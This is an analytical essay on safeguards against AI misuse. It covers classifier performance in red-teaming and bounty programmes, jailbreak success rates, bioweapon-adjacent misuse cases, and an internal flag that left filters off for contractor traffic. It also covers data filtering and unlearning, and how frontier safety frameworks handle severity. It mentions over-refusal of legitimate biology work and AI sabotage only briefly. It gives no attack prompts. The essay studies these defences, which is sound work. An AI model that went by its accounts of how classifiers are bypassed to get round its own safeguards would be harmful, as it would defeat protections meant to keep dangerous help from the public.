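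Monitoring is most reliable when the developer knows exactly what it is looking for. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, and 12,614 came from matching files against digital fingerprints of known images. A grant proposal has no such fingerprint, so a person usually has to weigh the evidence.

A developer can ban an account it concludes is dangerous, but the person may come back under another name. In May 2026, Anthropic banned every account it had tied to the chikungunya platform and worked with partners to take down the networks behind it, but the operator had access again within days.

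### How well classifiers work

The most detailed public measurements come from Anthropic's own researchers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids content on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote example requests and answers for each category. The team varied these using translation, paraphrase and known styles of attack, then trained the classifiers on the result.

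The team was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, and a universal one works on the vast majority of questions in a subject. The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs rewards programmes for finding security flaws, and about 183 took an active part. It offered them up to $15,000 for getting the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

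The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more selective version of their classifiers that focused on chemical weapons and needed less compute, and tested it with automated attacks. Against a model with only trained refusals, 86% of the attacks succeeded, compared with fewer than 5% against a model with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

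A smaller comparison shows how much each safeguard contributes. On a sample of prompts from the human testers, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with trained refusals. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of many questions while trying to get them past the safeguards. Trained refusals evidently add little against people who work hard to get around them, though they still stop many who simply ask.

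*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor. Further testing had exposed weaknesses in classifiers that score requests and answers separately, so the team switched to an "exchange classifier", which scores the two together. This was more robust but used 50% more compute. To reduce that, they added a first classifier that needs less compute, screens every exchange, and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

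In the final version, the front stage is a linear probe, which costs almost nothing because the answering model has already computed the internal activity it reads. In the paper's worked example, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion. The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic on to the larger classifier, and the system combined the two scores:

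$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In the table, a high-risk attack is one that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System (Cunningham and colleagues) | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Compute relative to the earlier design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
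| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe plus classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The saving in compute is large and credible, but the other two improvements need more careful interpretation. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 paper's 0.38%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the redesign itself accounts for a much smaller drop.

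The robustness figures rest on very few discoveries. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage one, 198,000 attempts should turn up 1.74 high-risk attacks on average. Treating discoveries as independent, the chance of finding one or none would be

$$e^{-1.74}(1 + 1.74) \approx 0.48$$

So a result this good would occur about half the time with no improvement. Even in a comparison with the oldest design in the table, the chance is about 12%. The team also changed the questions and the rewards between rounds. The red teaming therefore doesn't establish that the final system is the most robust of the four, though it may well be.

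### Attacks that get through

Nobody in the rewards programme found a universal jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer in as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Government testers seem particularly good at this. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its own risks, concludes that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources.

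Ordinary chatbots have done much worse in independent tests. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that researchers at Cisco, a networking company, obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted every attempt.

Cisco's result is hard to compare with Anthropic's figures because a success rate depends on what counts as success, and information about biological weapons ranges from encyclopedia material to laboratory instructions. Sharma and colleagues graded answers against a list of technical details and still had trouble separating harmless knowledge from usable help. Cisco's result is good evidence that a persistent user can get popular chatbots to discuss biological weapons, but it doesn't show whether the answers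 would have helped anyone make one.

A successful attack can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The team finds this only somewhat reassuring, because the gap between the two results suggests that someone could find an attack that lowers accuracy less.

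How much does an occasional failure matter? Sharma and colleagues argue that making a weapon takes many steps, and that a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. In the barest form of the argument, an attacker with a 60% chance at each of N independent steps, who needs a detailed answer every time, completes the whole process with probability

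$$P = 0.6^N$$

For ten steps, that is about 0.6%. The researchers' own model, which they present only as an illustration, also allows for partial answers. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and an attacker can try again.

thezvi disputes the underlying picture. An attacker may be stuck on only one or two steps, and then a single good answer could make a large difference. Which view is right depends mostly on the attacker. The multiplication is reasonable for a novice who needs help throughout, but it gives little reassurance about a trained scientist with a laboratory.

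### Requests that look alike

Anthropic's September report describes five biology cases. The people involved were trained scientists, and the report does not claim that any of them meant harm. Anthropic acted against the accounts because they had evaded its regional restrictions and because the work could have supported weapons development.

One researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this subject, so the whole exchange of thousands of messages took place on two weak models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models gave limited, mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. If Anthropic's own estimate is right, the safeguard achieved much of its purpose.

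In another case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. It supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the dosing and the statistics. The classifiers let this through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus by deleting a gene that helps it evade the immune system. Knowing which gene to delete is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that evasion.

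The other two cases, after chikungunya, involved using computers to design venoms and toxins, largely for therapeutic purposes. The classifier hardly intervened. Anthropic says this was intentional, because it had built the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons of catastrophic scale. New compounds that might become either painkillers or poisons were outside the classifier's scope.

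Better classifiers would help only up to a point, because the text often lacks the information that would settle such cases, and sometimes the user lacks it too. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If one of them had been asked the purpose of an experiment, an honest answer would have been wrong. Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in such areas, and that the strongest biological capabilities can be offered safely only to vetted users.

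A developer can also block too much. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, knowing that this would catch many harmless questions, and deliberately included requests that were very likely benign as a safety margin. After a large revision in August, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so by Anthropic's account Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak.

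These errors barely affect the average refusal rate. A rate of 0.05% means one request in 2,000, but most requests have nothing to do with pathogens, so the classifier may still block a virologist every day. In the 2025 tests, the extra refusals were also more noticeable on chemistry questions. The refusal rates that Wintermute and colleagues measured on routine biology tasks better reflect what such users experience.

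Because real attackers are rare, a flag is weak evidence against any one person. Suppose one request in a million is dangerous, and a classifier that flags 0.05% of requests catches it. Of the 500 requests flagged per million, 499 are innocent. This is tolerable if flagged users just get an answer from a slightly weaker model, but a flag alone would be a poor basis for banning someone.

### Safeguards that were not running

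The rates above apply only to classifiers that were running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its own classifiers had not run on some traffic for about eleven months. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company first deployed models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but did not run them on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test models until April 2026.

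A software flag meant only for internal use turned off both blocking and logging for about 50,000 people, so their roughly 133 million exchanges never reached a reviewer. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors' screening could not have stopped even someone seeking to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon.

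Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen everything the contractors had written in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming exercises. So few flags among 133 million exchanges make large-scale misuse unlikely, although a screening model can also miss misuse.

After the gap came to light, Anthropic also revised its February rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The February rating was very low, and thezvi gives the new one as low. So for some months Anthropic's published view of its own safety relied partly on a safeguard that a large group of users never encountered.

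Red teaming was very unlikely to find this, because testers attack the classifiers in front of them and have no reason to look for a route that has none. Sharma and colleagues had already encountered a small version of the problem. One report in their 2025 programme looked like a universal jailbreak, but they found that the classifier had worked and a programming error had let some text through after it was flagged.

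thezvi thinks Anthropic is right to worry most about similar gaps elsewhere, and adds that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had literally gone around them. The remedy is ordinary engineering, such as checking continuously that every route to the model passes through the safeguards. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company says it is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends.

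### What restriction offers that removal does not

Developers can adjust a restriction quickly. About two months after launching Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier with advice from experts, retrained the classifier and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Changing a filter on training data would have meant training a new model. Launching with a very broad block and narrowing it later also let people use the model for everything else, instead of waiting weeks or months for its release. Anthropic has also tightened its restrictions, adding classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development after it found users developing weapons software.

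Restriction also gives developers a record of who tried to use a capability, whereas they learn little about who wanted it if the model lacks it. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science but some with notable dual-use potential. It shared findings from its investigations with governments and other developers. Logs also help after a safeguard fails. When a few contractors gained unrestricted access to Mythos Preview, a more powerful model, Anthropic could check the logs to see what they had done. This monitoring reduces users' privacy, because a developer can only investigate conversations that it keeps and is willing to read.

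A user who is wrongly refused can ask the developer to reconsider, and the developer can then grant access or correct the classifier. If the capability had been removed from the model, the developer would have no access to grant. Such appeals are still more of a possibility than an established procedure. Anthropic invites feedback on Fable 5's safeguards, but that is far less than a right of appeal with a deadline and a reasoned decision.

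The developer can also withdraw access, but it cannot take back help it has already given. One Claude subscriber, probably a consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service, used the model to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on local computers with other models, so the ban did not affect it.

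## Which behaviours can be removed at all

A developer can build a classifier for any behaviour it can describe. Removal is harder because it has to leave a useful model. If that is impossible, removal is not an option, however dangerous the behaviour is. The developer can instead restrict the behaviour, decline to release the model, or train a much narrower one. For example, a model trained without any code will write neither malware nor useful programs.

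Whether a developer can separate a behaviour from the model's other abilities depends largely on how the model acquired it. Some dangerous abilities depend on precise knowledge found in few documents. Others are general skills, such as finding flaws in software, which develops from ordinary programming skill. Propensities, such as using abusive language or readily complying with harmful requests, require hardly any special knowledge. A strong model can also produce results that no training document contains.

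One task can involve several of these. To draft the chikungunya proposal, a model needs facts about the virus, skill at designing experiments and a willingness to help. A developer could filter out many of the facts, but experimental design is used throughout science, and willingness to help is much of what makes the model useful. It therefore makes sense to consider each ingredient separately, since removing just one may be enough to make the help poor.

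### Knowledge found in few documents

Filtering has worked best on subjects like virology and medicine, where a word list or a classifier can recognise most of the relevant text. Models seem to need that text to learn the subject. When Rathi and Radford trained models on general web pages, even the largest, with 1.8 billion parameters, did poorly on medical tests, so they switched to a more educational collection to give the models enough medical ability to remove. The largest model trained with token filtering answered common health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, with no major decline on ordinary instructions.

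However, the filter has to find nearly all of the relevant text. One experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering* uses a small model trained on short stories in English and Spanish, and tries to remove its knowledge of Spanish. When the filter missed even a few of the Spanish stories, the model became noticeably better at Spanish. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, similarly learned basic French by accident from fragments quoted in English documents. Siddiqui and colleagues add that tracing a capability back to the documents that produced it remains an open research problem. In practice, developers filter by subject and hope that the documents on that subject are the ones that teach the capability.

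Filtering training data by subject also removes related knowledge. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, the biology filter from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless.

Filtering more subjects out of a model's training data may make the removed knowledge only slightly harder to relearn. *Beyond Data Filtering* compares a weak filter, which removed only Wikipedia's biology articles, with a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. The weakly filtered model returned to the level of an unfiltered one after fine-tuning on about 85 million tokens of biology. The strictly filtered model needed 92 million, about 8% more. The models had only 254 million parameters, so the exact figure may not hold for large ones.

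### Skills that grow out of ordinary training

Finding a flaw in a program requires reading the code closely, working out what it does, and noticing where that differs from what its author intended. Programmers use the same skill when they debug. Filtering malware collections and write-ups of known attacks out of the training data would deny the model some precise knowledge, but it would probably still learn the general skill as long as the developer kept ordinary code.

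Barez and colleagues rank removal tasks by difficulty. The easiest is undoing the effect of particular training examples. Removing knowledge that many documents share is harder, and harder still if that knowledge is safe with some users and dangerous with others. The hardest abilities to remove are those that arise when a model combines basic competences, such as language understanding and reasoning, and that no one can trace to identifiable examples. They warn that a model might rebuild security exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, by combining basic programming concepts. This warning rests on argument rather than measurement, but the argument is strong for software because developers want models to keep those concepts.

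Low scores on tests of cybersecurity knowledge, like the one in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, are weak evidence that a model has lost the ability to find flaws in code. Such tests measure knowledge, and a model could fail them and still spot a mistake in a program it is given.

Removing a capability could also make a model less safe in other ways. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without a detailed understanding of vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them. A coding assistant without that understanding might write less secure software for all its users.

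OpenAI chose restriction for its model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company said Astra had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, which calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but limit its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first. This decision is what one would expect if removal would have weakened Astra's programming ability too much, but it does not prove that removal was impossible.

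### Toxic language and readiness to comply

Filtering unsafe text out of the training data can strengthen a harmful propensity. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. They gave the models ordinary safety training, then fine-tuned them on school maths problems, because even harmless fine-tuning of this sort tends to weaken trained refusals. They then counted how often the models complied with harmful requests. A model trained only on pages scored 0 complied 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for one trained on the unselected text.

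Adding text worked better than removing it. Including rewritten versions of moderately unsafe pages that explained the risks lowered the rate to 33.6%. Dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1%, and educational texts about why such requests are harmful lowered it to 20.0%. The team also marked unsafe passages with a special label. Models complied about 8% of the time when the label was used during their main training, compared with about 30% when it was introduced only in later fine-tuning.

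Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. They may be right, but the five-point rise could have other causes. Discarding every page scored above 0 also removes a lot of ordinary writing about history and conflict, and the researchers warn that training only on safe text could reduce factual coverage.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided this problem by keeping the amount of clean web text fixed and adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, up to 25% of the total. They then tried to make the resulting models, which had about a billion parameters, less toxic. Their main method was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while the model runs.

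The table compares the model trained on clean text with the one whose training text was 10% 4chan, the best mixture tested. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and language error measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Lower is better in every column.

| Treatment (Li and colleagues) | Toxicity, clean text | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Language error, clean text | Language error, 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
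| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment but less toxic under every treatment. Although strong steering damaged its language, weak steering brought its toxicity below the clean model's best score with almost no such damage.

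Li and colleagues explain the result by entanglement, in a narrower sense than the overlap between whole capabilities. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in its internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. If the direction for concept i is a vector v of length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

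A concept's entanglement can be measured by its largest overlap with any other concept in the model. At 0, a developer can push the model away from a concept such as toxicity without affecting any other. Near 1, doing so also disturbs some harmless concept. In a toy model with 12 features in 4 dimensions, where the largest overlap cannot be lower than 0.43, a feature that was rare in the training data was heavily entangled, and adding examples sharply reduced its entanglement. If large models behave the same way, a filter that misses some harmful training data could make later unlearning harder, because what the model learns from that data would be difficult to edit without side effects. The experiments did not test this.

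The evidence about misuse is weaker than the evidence about toxicity. Li and colleagues also attacked their models with 200 harmful requests, using an automated search for wording that breaks a model's defences. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the model trained with 4chan data. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. If we treat the two sets of attacks as independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 7.5 points about one time in eight. The extra damage to the 4chan-trained model's language may also have spoiled some of its harmful answers.

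Filtering has succeeded in biology, however, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the kind of target explains the difference. They say a model may have to understand a harmful behaviour to resist it, but only if the behaviour is a propensity that requires no precise knowledge. Scientific and engineering facts are precise and come from a small subset of documents, so a filter can keep them out. They also retested models from *Safety Pretraining*. The filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones, and they remained vulnerable to prompts that contained a series of examples.

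O'Brien and colleagues present this as speculation, and the evidence supports it only indirectly, because it comes from comparing experiments that used different model sizes, filters and measures of success. O'Brien and colleagues measured what a model knew, whereas Maini and colleagues measured how well a model's refusals lasted. A direct test would take two otherwise identical models and filter a subject out of one and a propensity out of the other.

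Some of the trouble with toxicity filters may instead come from discarding whole documents. Rathi and Radford targeted medical knowledge, not toxicity, yet their document filter interfered with refusal training, while their token filter did not.

The experiments suggest that filtering out toxic text lowers a model's default toxicity somewhat, but they do not show that it can remove the propensity. The clean model in the table still scored 41.4, far above zero, which is unsurprising because abuse consists mostly of ordinary words. Filtering may also make a model harder to correct afterwards.

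Developers who want to change a model's tendencies during the main training seem to do better by adding data than by removing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to the training data to improve these tendencies from the start. The method had a marginal effect on general capabilities and did not obviously require filtering the rest of the data.

### Abilities that no document contains

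While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a news report in which British officials confirm a "previously undisclosed discovery" about cryptography now in use.

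If nobody had published the weaknesses, there was no text about them to filter out. This is an inference, because neither company mentions filtering or unlearning. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A safeguard in the policy layer can be that specific, but it would be much harder to edit the weights so that a model could do algebra without being able to apply it to a particular cipher.

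Withholding a finding leaves the ability that produced it in the models. A developer could try to weaken that ability by filtering the research literature on code-breaking out of the training data. The model would probably become worse at code-breaking, but it would keep whatever it had learned from the rest of mathematics, and no one has shown how well it could break codes with that knowledge alone.

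Some discoveries later become ordinary knowledge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described two results that its researchers had reached with Claude Mythos Preview in July or earlier. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affects any system in use.

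Now that these attacks are public, a developer could filter them out of its next training set, though a model as capable as Mythos Preview might find them again. The two companies' decision not to publish the later methods keeps those methods from attackers and out of other developers' training data. This protection may be temporary, since both companies acknowledge that others could make similar discoveries.

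### Whether a model can work out what it never read

The cryptographic results strengthen an older argument against removal. As models become better at reasoning, filtering out a fact may achieve less, because the model could reconstruct it from what it still knows. Siddiqui and colleagues list this as a complication of filtering. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model made to forget one way of synthesising a dangerous chemical might find another that is harder to detect.

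Direct evidence for the argument is patchy. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use a missing fact when the prompt supplied it, but this doesn't show that they could derive it. GPT-2 learned French from French text in its training data, so it didn't have to derive the language either. The protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues come closer. Fine-tuning a filtered model on non-viral proteins alone restored part of its ability to rank viral mutations, so something learned from other proteins evidently carried over to viruses, but through further training rather than reasoning. The cryptographic discoveries show that models can help researchers reach important results that nobody had published, but this evidence is limited to mathematics.

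Rathi and Radford found that filters become more effective as models grow, up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same up to 3 billion. This suggests that larger models are not better at filling the gaps that filters leave. But these models are small by current standards, and the tests mostly measured how well they predicted text or sequences, with no opportunity for extended reasoning. The trend could reverse in a model that can work on a problem for hours, though no one has yet shown that it does.

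Filters probably work best for facts that someone had to measure and worst for facts that a capable reasoner could deduce. A weakness in a cipher follows from the cipher's definition, so a model can in principle find it by reasoning and often check it by computation. A model cannot deduce the year in which an organisation was founded. The effect of a mutation on a virus falls in between, because a model can guess it from related proteins but only an experiment can confirm the guess. Filters may work less well for chemistry than for virology, since chemists routinely plan new syntheses from known reactions.

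To find out whether a filtered model can still work out results in the missing subject, a developer would have to give it time to reason, ask it for such results, and compare its answers with those of an otherwise identical unfiltered model. A test of recall is not enough, because the model might be able to derive results it cannot recall.

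## Severity and irreversible harm in frontier safety frameworks

Removing a capability may seem worth a large loss of usefulness if the harm it could cause is severe enough. The largest developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have published frontier safety frameworks, in which they set out in advance which harms worry them most and how they will respond ("frontier" refers to the most capable models). These frameworks define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice also commit to writing a framework.

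### How severe is severe

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, describes catastrophic risk without figures, giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. For new biological and chemical weapons, it adds a benchmark of consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates "severe" harm from merely "significant" harm without quantifying either.

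California's frontier AI law sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would therefore be catastrophic under the law but fall short of OpenAI's definition. OpenAI addresses the legal definitions in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and says its other safety work covers smaller harms. An argument based on severe harm therefore applies to quite different capabilities depending on which definition the speaker uses.

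### When harm cannot be undone

OpenAI does not track a capability on grounds of severity alone. Under the Preparedness Framework, the risk must meet five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from frontier AI to the severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the scale given above.
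4. Net new: without frontier AI, the tools of about 2021 would not have allowed the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of attacker.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI's fifth criterion for tracking a capability is that its harm be instantaneous or irremediable, and a harm can be one without being the other. A cyberattack on a power grid does its damage immediately, but engineers can usually restore the grid. An engineered epidemic may take months to spread, and by then nobody can reverse it. Both would meet the criterion, so a capability on OpenAI's list may threaten harm that is sudden but repairable.

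Three areas currently pass all five tests: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear weapons are not on the list, which shows that severity alone is not enough. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a lower category for further research, explaining that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting and that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. It removed persuasion from the framework and handles it through usage rules.

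Google includes harmful manipulation in its framework and considers whether harm can be repaired when deciding how tightly to guard a model's weights. For biological and similar weapons, it reasons that defences are hard to build, so a leak could do great damage. For cyberattacks, it expects automated defence and social adaptation to help. For manipulation, it notes that harm develops more slowly and that society can defend itself. Google still recommends the same security level for all three, 2+, which is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals.

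Anthropic applies the idea of irreversibility mainly to a different danger, sabotage by an AI system that companies or governments rely on. It says irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed, since people can usually repair the damage they find. The European code lists being hard to reverse as one of the features that help make a risk "systemic", its term for the large-scale risks it covers.

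All of these definitions concern harm that cannot be undone. A decision can also be irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights, and that can matter even if the harm is moderate.

### What a developer must do at a threshold

OpenAI's framework has two capability levels. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model and must protect its weights during development. A model reaches "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to laboratory tools, it can carry out the whole process without human intervention. At that level, OpenAI must already have the safeguards in place during development, and it commits to halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

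Anthropic also separates known weapons from new ones, but for each it states both what it will do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with red teaming, security for the weights and exemptions for trusted users. The threshold for new weapons is a model that can stand in for the few hundred specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier. At that threshold, Anthropic promises to extend the same protections to more kinds of request. It recommends much stricter protection across the industry, enough that even well-funded teams would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or steal its weights. That would probably take the fourth of the five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone,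 so at the more dangerous threshold it promises less than it believes the danger requires.

A model reaches Google's biology threshold if its help to attackers with low to medium resources results in additional *expected* harm on a severe scale. Expected harm combines the size of the harm with its likelihood. Before releasing such a model, Google has to assess the remaining risk and write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google does not require misuse safeguards for internal use or further development of the model, whereas OpenAI does at its Critical level.

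Signatories of the European code set their own risk tiers. They commit to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they commit to take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model, or withdrawing it from the market.

| Framework and threshold | What the developer commits to | Place of removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | Misuse safeguards before release; security for the weights | Filtering and unlearning are optional safeguards |
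| OpenAI, Critical | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Not required |
| Anthropic, known biological and chemical weapons | Classifiers, trusted access, red teaming, security for the weights | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, new biological and chemical weapons | The same protections over more kinds of request; policy advice to governments | Not mentioned |
| Google, biological and similar weapons | Safety case before release; recommended security level 2+ | Absent from its examples of safeguards |
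| European code, tiers set by each signatory | Proceed only if risks are acceptable; safeguards that withstand attack | Cleaning the training data is one option |

None of the four frameworks requires a developer to remove a capability. They call for restricting use and protecting the weights, and mention filtering, if at all, only as an example of what a developer might do. OpenAI comes closest to rejecting a general duty to remove capabilities, writing in its list of changes that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability".

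Removal could still matter earlier, by keeping a model below a threshold. Under its framework, Google considers a model acceptable for release if testing shows that it has not reached any of the listed levels. Trained refusals don't help a model pass such a test. OpenAI evaluates a version of the model that almost never refuses, and adds fine-tuning where appropriate, for example if it plans to release the weights. Testers who try hard enough should therefore find a capability that is merely suppressed, but not one that the model never learned. So a developer that filters its training data well might never have to argue that its classifiers are good enough.

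The commitments are also looser than the word "require" suggests. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Anthropic refers to a "strong argument", and Google concedes that its assessments often involve subjective judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because outsiders cannot tell whether a safeguard is sufficient without a stated level of acceptable risk.

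OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version by early December. On November 18, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a fuller account of its safeguards that covers alignment, isolated test environments, blocking and monitoring.

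### The argument from severity

Someone could still hold that the developers ought to demand more of themselves. The reasoning is that the harm would be catastrophic and nobody could undo it, so the capability must be absent from the model. As stated, the conclusion does not follow, because several steps are missing. A complete version needs six premises:

1. Someone could use the capability to cause a catastrophe that cannot be undone.
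2. Access to the model would make this meaningfully more likely.
3. Any restriction on the capability will sometimes fail.
4. A single failure could be enough.
5. The developer can actually make the capability absent.
6. No other course would reduce the risk as well at a lower cost.

The first premise is most certain in biology. OpenAI estimates that millions of people could die if more people gained the ability to create a new agent as dangerous as smallpox and others in the top US category, with few defences available. The premise is less certain in cybersecurity. OpenAI warns that attacks on military and industrial systems could lead to catastrophe, whereas Google thinks defenders could adapt.

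OpenAI measures uplift in biology against the tools of 2021, Google against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new weapons, against the best models of 2023. These fixed baselines stop a capability from looking harmless merely because rival products already offer it. Developers can use them to judge whether AI has created a danger, but to know what removing a capability from one model would achieve, they have to ask what an attacker could get elsewhere today. If an equally capable model is freely available, removal may prevent almost no harm, even if the capability is far above every threshold.

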